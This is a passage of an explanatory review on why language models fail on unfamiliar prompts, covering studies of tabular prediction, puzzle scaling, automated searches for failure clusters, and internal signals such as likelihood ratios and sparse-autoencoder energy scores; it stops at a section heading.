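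Changing the programming language alters many things at once, so Garnelo and Czarnecki's (2026) *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* is a useful comparison because it varied one property of a task at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a table of numbers in which each row had a label, such as healthy or ill, and was asked to label new rows in one response without running code. Claude did badly at this task, which older statistical methods do well.

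The researchers, who also develop AI models for tables, first checked for contamination. They removed every row with one label from the examples, then asked about rows with that label. A method that learns only from the examples cannot give the missing label, so it scores zero. Claude identified the missing labels almost perfectly in two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, so it must have learned them in training. After this and other checks, 11 of the 19 datasets remained.

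They then tested five explanations for the failures.

- **Overlapping groups.** If Claude needed clearly separated groups, moving the groups apart should have helped. It improved less than any other method with room to improve, and stayed far behind the rest even when the groups no longer overlapped.
- **Table format.** If Claude lost track of columns when a table became lines of text, it should have failed to find an answer placed in one of them. It copied the right column nearly every time, even among 60.
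- **Long numbers.** Rounding to one decimal place made no difference, so long strings of digits weren't the problem.
- **Too many questions at once.** Asking for a half or a quarter as many labels per prompt didn't help.
- **Number of columns.** Claude's accuracy fell as columns were added. The eight standard methods in the comparison stayed level or improved.

To vary the number of columns, the researchers multiplied each row by a table of random numbers. A row with the values 3 and 5 might gain a column equal to 0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, and another equal to 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.6. Each new column mixes the old ones, so going from 2 columns to 64 adds no information. They scored each method by

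normalised score = (accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the commonest label) / (accuracy of the best standard method − accuracy of always guessing the commonest label)

At about 16 columns, Claude's score on most of the 11 datasets was zero or below, no better than always giving the most common label. The score also fell on 20 artificial datasets whose points actually lay in two dimensions.

With two columns, Claude behaved like a method that labels each point by its neighbours. It agreed with one such method, a Gaussian process, on 91.6% of points. On the main datasets, which mostly have more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with it on more than 64.8% of rows. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested whether Claude was following a standard method but giving up more often as columns were added. They replaced each method's answer with the commonest label with probability

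z = σ(a × d + b)

where d is the number of columns, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are chosen to match Claude as closely as possible. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

That result is still compatible with Claude guessing at random on many rows. Suppose a model follows a standard method on 30% of rows and guesses at random on the rest. In a balanced choice between two labels, it will agree with the method 30% + 35% = 65% of the time, and switching some of the method's answers to a fixed label will not raise the agreement. Asking Claude for the same labels several times would help show how much it is guessing.

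The experiment is a good example of how to trace a decline along one axis, because the researchers kept the information in the table fixed and tested rival explanations separately. It doesn't show that missing training data caused the decline. Tables with dozens of columns are common on the web, and comparing two rows takes more arithmetic when there are more columns. A standard method does that arithmetic exactly on a computer, while Claude had to do it without running code. Repeating the sweep with code allowed would show how much of the decline comes from calculation.

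### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, set off an argument about this problem. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

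The models' accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the algorithm. The researchers took these results as a sign of basic limits in how such models reason.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11. The paper suggests that river-crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

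Alex Lawsen replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The models had to write out every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so the limit of 64,000 tokens left fewer than two tokens per move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat was too small, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the unsolvable puzzles was right.

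The length limit doesn't fully explain the failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens per move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, split the task into smaller steps and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks. However, the models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable.

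A sharp fall in accuracy can also come from a small, constant error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete the 255 moves for 8 disks without a mistake 77% of the time, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks less than 2% of the time. The success rate falls steeply as disks are added, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

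Neither side measured how often the puzzles occur in training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so models probably don't fail it for lack of exposure. The suggestion that river crossings are unfamiliar is also doubtful, because the version with three couples and a two-person boat is centuries old and appears in many puzzle collections. Apple's puzzles described the people as actors and their agents, so the wording may have been less familiar than the problem.

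Testers also have to rule out tokenization as a cause of failure. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenizers could reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly. That proves the program can be written in tokens, but a model might still track long runs of invisible tokens less accurately than words.

People often conclude that training data is missing without doing any of these checks. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell datasets, blames models' uneven abilities on a lack of training data. One of his examples is complex analysis in bioinformatics, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. Ho may be right, but a model could also score this low with plentiful data if the task is difficult.

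### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

Language models can sometimes solve problems whose answers are missing from their training data. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Neither this proof nor the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May can have been in any model's training data. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more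 dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

Not every "open" problem gives such clear evidence. Sharma and Chopra cite a project in which an AI agent based on Google's Gemini worked through 700 problems that a database listed as open. It settled 13, eight of them by finding a solution that was already published. An answer can therefore be in a training set even when experts think it doesn't exist.

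The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can help to produce a correct answer that was absent from its data. It doesn't show how far that answer lay from the data, because nobody has an equally hard but more familiar problem for comparison, and each step of a long proof may resemble published mathematics. The literature already contains the conjecture, failed attempts to prove it and a century and a half of related theorems.

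Successes of this kind also come from a search. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty step. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One correct proof is enough for mathematics, but it is little evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds. Finding where a model fails requires a success rate on a defined set of problems.

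Sharma and Chopra use earlier results of this kind to argue that difficulty can't explain the low scores they report, since models that can do research mathematics should be able to handle a beginner's exercise. But tasks can be difficult in different ways. A model that is good at finding ideas for proofs may still be bad at tracking hundreds of positions on a Brainfuck tape.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a harder kind of novelty is still beyond language models. In a position paper described by The Decoder, he says they are good at deduction and induction but can't invent a new kind of cause to explain an observation. Proving a theorem doesn't test that claim directly, because a proof starts from agreed definitions.

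### Harnesses that make each call familiar

Coding agents do better than bare models partly because of their harness, the software that selects the model's input, runs its tools and stores its results. Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argue in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (2026) that a harness can also help a system handle new kinds of problem. shashikant86 summarises their argument in *RLM Code*, writing that generalisation doesn't have to come only from training a larger model on more tasks and longer texts.

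Zhang and Khattab's main example is the recursive language model. MIT CSAIL, where Khattab works, describes it as treating a long prompt like a file on disk. The model writes short pieces of code that call the model again on parts of the file, then combines the results. A model trained only on short texts might do badly on one of 250,000 tokens, but each of these calls gives it a short text. Zhang and Khattab describe the calls as locally in-distribution, meaning that each prompt is of a familiar kind even though the complete task may be unlike anything in the training data.

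*Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) describes a reproduction in which Ben Burtenshaw trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this harness on inputs of 32,000 tokens. The skill carried over to inputs of the same type eight times as long, and to a different task about spam. If this holds more widely, the point at which failures begin will depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck fit that view, because the Python generator turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

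Even with the harness, a model still needs to know how to divide a task correctly. To count how many emails in a collection contain a link, it can split the collection into chunks, count the matching emails in each and add the totals. If it uses the same method to count how many different people sent the emails, it will double-count anyone whose emails appear in two chunks. The final answer would be wrong even though each call was easy and familiar.

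Hurley tested whether training in the harness makes this mistake more common, using 13 pairs of such tasks. In one run, the trained model seemed to do much worse than the untrained one at counting people relative to counting emails, a difference of 46 percentage points. When only the random seed was changed, the difference shrank to 8 points. The two models double-counted equally often in both runs. Hurley therefore found no evidence of the effect, but the experiment was too small to rule it out.

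*Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that breaking a task into more steps, or controlling each step more closely, can lower the final success rate. Harnesses that specified only the first few steps and left the rest to the agent sometimes outperformed fully planned ones.

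## Automated searches for clusters of failure

An automated search collects a model's failures and looks for what they have in common. It can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test, whereas tests with esoteric languages or wide tables start from a tester's guess about what is unfamiliar to the model. Getting from single errors to a failure region takes four steps.

1. Gather many failures, along with questions the model got right.
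2. Group the failures that resemble one another.
3. Describe what each group has in common.
4. Write new prompts that fit the description and others that narrowly miss it, and compare the failure rates.

Researchers have worked mostly on the first three steps, but without the fourth, a group of failures could be a coincidence.

### Telling a cluster from chance

Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of the 1,000 are about time zones. If the failures have nothing to do with the topic, the model should get about 2 of those 50 wrong. The second column of numbers shows what happens if it gets 30 wrong.

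| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 50 time-zone questions | 2 (4%) | 30 (60%) |
| Failures among the other 950 | 38 (4%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| Difference in failure rate | 0 points | 58.9 points |
| Chance of at least this many in the group by luck | 61% | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The last row comes from counting the ways to spread 40 failures over 1,000 questions. The chance that exactly k of them land in the group is

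P(k) = C(40, k) × C(960, 50 − k) / C(1000, 50)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up from k = 30 to k = 40 gives the tiny number in the table, so luck can't explain the second case.

That calculation assumes the tester chose the group before looking at the failures, but a program that searches for bad groups chooses them afterward. When failures are scattered, a given group of 50 has only a 1.2% chance of containing six or more, but if the program examines 100 independent groups, the chance that at least one of them does is about 70%. A group with six failures would have a failure rate of 12%, three times the average, and a language model could easily write a plausible description of it. On 50 fresh questions of the same kind, a group that scored badly by chance should produce about 2 failures, while the time-zone group should produce about 30.

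Evaluating a group of inputs requires counting its successes as well as its failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of failures in the group divided by the number of successes in it. The clustered group above has a coverage of 75% and an error ratio of 1.5. A method that groups only failures can't calculate the error ratio, because its groups contain no successes.

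Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, turned the check into a procedure called JANUS. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that involved looking up codes in documents full of tables. They chose ten yes/no properties in advance, such as whether a question needed a chain of three lookups instead of one. On half the questions, they compared error rates with and without each property, then shuffled the yes/no labels to see how large a difference chance could produce. A property that passed this test also had to show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the other half.

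Across all the questions, Claude's error rate was 65% on those with the longer chain and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five of them involved the longer chain, so they mostly describe one weakness. A standard permutation test, with a correction for testing many properties, confirmed the same six and produced fewer false alarms than JANUS in simulations.

Neither method confirmed anything on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the failures there were scattered, because in simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a difference 80% of the time only when the difference was about 36 points for one benchmark and 46 for the other.

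### How ProbeLLM finds and groups failures

A fixed benchmark may contain too few questions of any one kind to reveal a region of failure. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts from benchmark questions the target model got wrong and uses a second model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, to write new ones in two ways. In Macro mode, GPT-5.2 is given typical examples of the questions so far and asked to write one on a different topic. In Micro mode, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as swapping a name.

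To decide which question to build on next, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each question is a point in a tree, and the questions written from it are its branches. The system favours the question with the highest score:

score = failure rate of the questions written from it + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has already built on this question, N is the same count for the question's parent, and β sets how much extra weight rarely tried questions get. Suppose β is 1 and N is 12. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The system tries the second question next, because two attempts are too few to estimate its failure rate reliably.

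ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 can run Python or search the web to find the answer, and then judges whether the target model's response matches it. Five human annotators accepted about 94% of the reference answers they checked and agreed with all the judge's verdicts. The remaining 6% could matter for strong models, because a wrong reference answer usually makes a correct response count as a failure. If a model's measured error rate is 30%, bad reference answers could account for about a fifth of its failures.

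The next step is to group the failures. GPT-5.2 first describes how each response went wrong, and the system embeds the question and this description together so that the groups reflect mistakes as well as topics. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense regions among these embeddings, leaving isolated points out of every cluster and labeling them noise.

A language model then writes a description of each cluster. It receives a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, with each edge failure paired with the nearest question that the target model got right. The pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad. One cluster concerned database design. A model asked to design a library database without redundant data stored each author in the table of books, even though it had also created a table of authors.

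The algorithm stops after producing these descriptions, so it never tests them on new questions. *TRUE* (2026) describes one way to test such descriptions, by adding the suspected cause of failure to questions the model solved, removing it from questions the model failed, and measuring the change.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer a proof that Micro mode will identify a failure region, but they assume that failures cluster. They suppose that every close variant of a failed question has a probability of at least p of failing too, and conclude that n independent variants will produce another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One more failure is also weak evidence of a failure region, because a model that gets 95% of the variants right will still fail at least one of 20 about 64% of the time.

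### ProbeLLM's results on 12 models

The researchers ran 100 rounds of questions for each combination of 12 models and five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b, on questions derived from a language-understanding benchmark, to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, on Python problems. The search favours questions that models are likely to get wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

For four of the models, the researchers compared the clusters with those among failures on the original benchmarks.

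| Model | Clusters from benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average failures per ProbeLLM cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 | 10.6 |

Some of the extra clusters may be by-products of the search, because micro mode is designed to write near-copies of failed questions. A cluster of a dozen failures might be little more than variations on one question. HDBSCAN also left many failures out of any cluster, labelling between 32% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of each model's failures as noise across the five models reported.

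Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested how much the clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings by varying the minimum cluster size from 3 to 15 and a second setting, which affects how dense a region must be, from 1 to 9. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they measured how often the pair stayed together under the others. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The researchers call this stable, but at 0.55, the average pair was split up or partly discarded as noise under 45% of the settings.

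Results can also depend heavily on which model writes the questions. On Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 20% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 71% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Across four benchmarks, switching from Claude to Llama raised the number of failure clusters from 6 to 11. Llama is the weaker of the two writers, so faulty questions may account for some of the extra failures.

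Newer models tended to have fewer clusters. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75% and 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 averaged 29% and had 5 clusters, including one about a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Part of that decline is expected, because the algorithm has less to cluster when a model fails less often.

### Sorting failures by cause

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues sort failures by type of mistake, regardless of topic. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the catalogue it produced. For each wrong answer, GPT-OSS-120B receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct response needs, checks the wrong answer against each point and gives the first major error a short label. It then merges the labels into categories and assigns each failure to one. Repeating this within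 a category produces finer subcategories.

ErrorAtlas covers 83 models and 35 datasets. The researchers sampled about 10% of the failures, roughly 7,000, and derived 17 categories from them. The most common were leaving out a required element (15.6%), misinterpreting the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Factual errors made up only 5.7%. On three demanding benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were often slips in calculation or counting. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore come from weakness in a skill it wasn't designed to test.

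These categories aren't failure regions. Models left out a required element in 31 of the 35 datasets, so that category doesn't identify any set of prompts to avoid. ErrorMap also analyses only wrong answers, so it can't compare failure rates inside and outside a group. It is more useful for working out what went wrong within a region that another method has found.

The individual labels are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 examples by hand, 25% of the new labels named a different error. A second language model accepted 91% of the analyses, but checking an explanation is easier than producing one. The broad categories were more stable, with precision and recall against the original categories both at 88% when the researchers used a larger sample and reworded instructions. With a smaller sample and a smaller model, recall fell to 52%.

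### Skill trees and searches through Wikipedia

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups all the questions in a benchmark, including those the tested model got right. A language model writes a short phrase naming the skill each question tests. The system embeds these phrases and splits them into clusters, then keeps splitting each cluster until every branch of the tree ends in a single question. On the MATH competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on the branch about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on the one about geometry with trigonometry.

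EvalTree reports a branch as weak if a binomial test finds that accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on both the branch and each of its sufficiently large sub-branches. This prevents a weakness in abstract algebra from appearing as a weakness in algebra generally. The method doesn't correct for testing many branches, but when Zeng and colleagues sorted held-out questions into the same tree, accuracy on the weak branches was generally still below the threshold. They also created artificial test results with ten planted weaknesses, which EvalTree recovered better than two earlier methods in most comparisons.

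A benchmark tree can't reveal weaknesses in subjects the benchmark leaves out. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. Their method, stochastic error ascent, starts with 40 random paragraphs, and GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one. If a model gets more than half the questions about a paragraph wrong, the method finds similar paragraphs and tests some of them next. It stops searching from a paragraph if the similar paragraphs it leads to are too easy for the model. A run of 20 rounds uses 20,000 questions.

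The eight models got an average of 38% of these questions wrong, compared with 30% of those from AutoBencher, an earlier method. When the researchers instead chose every batch of paragraphs at random, the error rate barely rose as the search went on. If failures were scattered evenly, moving to similar paragraphs would have worked no better than choosing at random, so the models' factual errors must cluster by subject to some extent.

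The clusters have blurry edges, though. Song and colleagues trained a small model to predict which items would cause failures, and it was right less than 70% of the time on new items. The search also depends on its first 40 paragraphs, because it spreads outwards from failures it has already found.

### What a search can miss

To see whether automatic methods find the failure groups that exist, Stringham and colleagues used 4,900 school mathematics problems already labeled by skill. They counted a skill as a failure group if the model got at least one problem wrong for every two it got right. GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. Most of each model's errors were therefore outside these groups.

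Four automatic methods had mixed success at rediscovering the known groups. One came close by showing GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking for their shared properties, but an established method that clusters embeddings did not. A search that finds no region is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Human checks can help find clusters of failure. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. In tests on detecting toxic comments, the best versions achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. ProbeLLM relies much more on one language model, since GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, judged the responses and described the mistakes. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about something, it could repeat the error at all three stages and report a weakness that the target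 model doesn't have.

### Regions with other causes

A failure region that reappears on fresh questions may still have nothing to do with missing data. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had trouble with lookup chains even though the documents contained every fact it needed. The chains may have been harder because three lookups take more work than one. Claude may also have had little practice with such chains in training, but we can't tell from the error rates.

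Post-training and grading can also create a region of failure. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. GPT-4 ranked low largely because it refused such requests, as its developers intended.

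Song and colleagues attribute some of the clusters they found to gaps in training data, but facts that appear only a few times in the data are a likelier explanation. The test paragraphs came from Wikipedia, and Song and colleagues note that developers train language models on it, so the models had probably processed many of the paragraphs they failed on.

Training a model on material from its weak areas comes closer to testing why it fails there. Zeng and colleagues generated practice problems for the skills that EvalTree had identified as weak and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. The model's gain on MATH was 2.5 times as large as its gain from the same number of general mathematics problems. This shows that targeting the weak areas helped, but extra training can also improve a skill that was already common in the original training data. A search for clusters can't show whether that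 data lacked the relevant material.

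## Signals inside the model that a prompt is unfamiliar

The numbers a model computes while processing a prompt might show whether the prompt is unfamiliar to it. A failure rate can't show this, only that the model does badly on that kind of prompt. If the internal numbers differed reliably between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, a tester could recognise an unfamiliar one without searching the training data, perhaps even before the model answers. Most of this research uses open-weight models because outsiders can't see the internal numbers of commercial ones.

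### Why improbable text isn't always unfamiliar

Surprisal is the easiest signal to obtain, since a model calculates the probability of every token anyway. Average surprisal over thousands of event descriptions rose for events after the cutoff dates of talkie and other historical models. Surprisal is much less reliable for a single prompt.

Length is part of the reason a text's probability is a poor signal of unfamiliarity. Every token adds to the total surprisal, so a long familiar text is usually less probable than a short strange one. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether probability alone could separate posts from online newsgroups, which they treated as familiar, from single sentences about films. They measured success by AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing.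 Llama 2 7B scored 0.008 because the newsgroup posts were much longer, and it nearly always gave them the lower probability.

Dividing surprisal by length removes that problem but leaves others. Some familiar text is unpredictable. A random ten-digit number has about 33 bits of surprisal no matter how many phone numbers the model trained on, because each digit could be any of ten. Unfamiliar text can also be easy to predict. If a prompt repeats one meaningless sentence 50 times, a model can predict most of it by copying, although few documents look like that.

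An unfamiliar task may also be written in ordinary words. In "What is 27 + 35 in base 9?", only the last number is unusual. If a model gives "9" a 1 in 64 chance after "in base", the "9" adds just 6 bits to the prompt's total surprisal, probably fewer than a rare surname would.

### Correcting surprisal with a second model

A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a pretrained model and a version of it that was fine-tuned on the familiar kind of text:

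S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Let S be the probability of text x under the base model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model. A high S suggests that x is unlike the fine-tuning data. The logarithm of S, in bits, is the surprisal of x under the fine-tuned model minus its surprisal under the base model. A random phone number in x adds about 33 bits to both surprisals, so it has little effect on the difference.

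Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on contracts. A new contract might have a surprisal of 700 bits under the base model and 600 under the fine-tuned one, while a sentence about a film might have 40 and 46. Surprisal alone would rank the contract as far less familiar. Subtracting the base model's surprisal from the fine-tuned model's gives −100 bits for the contract and +6 for the film sentence, which correctly ranks the film sentence as less familiar.

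The table gives some of the AUC scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences about films | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests of 150 known types | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

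The ratio did worse than probability alone on spam text messages. The method assumes that unfamiliar text is still normal human language, but spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelt word is improbable under both models, so it hardly changes the ratio. Theorists who study whether OOD detection is learnable had similarly concluded that a detector needs some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

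The ratio worked poorly on short questions because they contained too little text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve maths problems, on yes/no questions about general knowledge. The ratio for the question alone had an AUC of only 0.13. When they instead calculated the ratio for MetaMath's answer, given the question, the AUC rose to 0.75. MetaMath's answers to unfamiliar questions were often odd. For example, when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them.

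But for a model fine-tuned on law, the same calculation scored 0.13 on the yes/no questions, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.89. A tester would need examples of unfamiliar questions to know which version to use.

The ratio also measures only how similar a prompt is to the fine-tuning set, not whether it lies outside all of the model's training data. Llama 2's pretraining data probably included many film reviews, and the method relies on the base model having been trained on a broad range of human language. Finding text that was new to the base model itself would require a reference model with wider training, such as the modern twin of Talkie.

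An earlier study has the same limitation. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA's internal representations of new texts with its representations of a dataset chosen as familiar. When the new texts came from different datasets, a simple measure of the angle between representations distinguished them from the familiar texts with an AUC of at least 0.99, without fine-tuning. It was less accurate when the familiar and new texts were requests on the same subject, such as bank transfers and account balances, with an AUC of 0.89 for the smallest model and 0.96 for the largest. LLaMA evidently represents different subjects and styles differently, but it could do that even if all of them were common in its training data.

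### Sparse autoencoders and the energy score

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of unfamiliarity in the model's internal state. After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, and in Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many different ideas.

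A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a combination of features from a much larger set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used one with 65,536 features. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could recognise, such as text about cooking. For an internal state x, the autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(Wx + b), and then x̂ = Dz

- z lists how strongly each feature is active. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off.
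- W, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns.
- x̂ is its reconstruction of x.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z). The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second encourages the use of few features, and λ sets the balance between them.

An unfamiliar input might need more features than usual, or features that are rarely active, and the reconstruction might still be poor. Suresh and colleagues combine these signs in an energy score:

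F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, one active 10% of the time adds 2.2 times, and one active half the time adds nothing.

According to the paper, this scaling makes the two parts comparable. But the first part is about 1 for a typical training input, while the average score on ordinary stories was 527.9. If the researchers applied the formula as written, nearly all of that score came from the features.

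### A model that had never met a typing error

Suresh and colleagues tested the score in a setting where they knew which inputs were unfamiliar. They trained a model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. In most language models, a typo splits a word into unusual tokens. This model processed text one character at a time, so a typo changed only the word's letters.

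They then put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words, by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals. The number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, the model's sixth layer had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text.

The energy score rose too, from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. It was also higher for correctly spelt text in an unfamiliar style, averaging 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The score separated clean stories from misspelt ones better than two older measures, the entropy of the model's predictions and Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an internal state lies from the average, allowing for how much states normally vary in each direction.

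| Measure | AUC, typos in 20% of words | AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The researchers also tested whether the model learned more from high-scoring text. They sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy score and fine-tuned the model on each group separately. Training on stories from the top 30% gave a final loss over 3% lower than training on the bottom 10%, and training on the top group reached the bottom group's final loss in two thirds of the steps. This suggests that the model was not equally prepared for all the misspelt stories.

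Misspelt text might need more features even in a model trained on plenty of it, because random errors add information. A good control would be a second model trained on stories with typos. If its feature count stayed flat as the typos increased, lack of exposure would better explain the rise in the first model.

### Typos in Llama and GPT models

Suresh and colleagues added typos to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model. Most of the reasoning model's written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the errors. Llama also used more features as the number of typos increased.

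These typos are much less clearly out-of-distribution than those in the children's stories. The web contains plenty of misspelt words, and the paper says Llama probably encountered many in training. Text with a typo in every twentieth word is probably well within Llama's training distribution, while text with errors in most words is presumably much rarer. On the same children's stories, Llama's average energy score rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos, but the scores for clean and misspelt text overlapped more than in the small model.

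Typos also make a question harder. Swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual", which could change the meaning of a statistics question. The researchers left numerals unchanged to avoid this kind of error. Because Llama processes text as tokens rather than single characters, a misspelling can also break a common word into several less common tokens. The children's stories experiment avoided this complication.

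Llama's drop on MMLU is also suspiciously large. It lost almost 16 percentage points when 5% of words had typos. On MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to be free of contamination, it lost only 7.4 points, from 53.7% to 46.3%, when 75% of words had typos. Suresh and colleagues describe the trend on MMLU-CF as similar but "somewhat dampened". One explanation is that Llama had partly memorised the original questions and small changes in spelling disrupted its recall, which would account for much of the drop on MMLU.

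### Whose boundary an autoencoder finds

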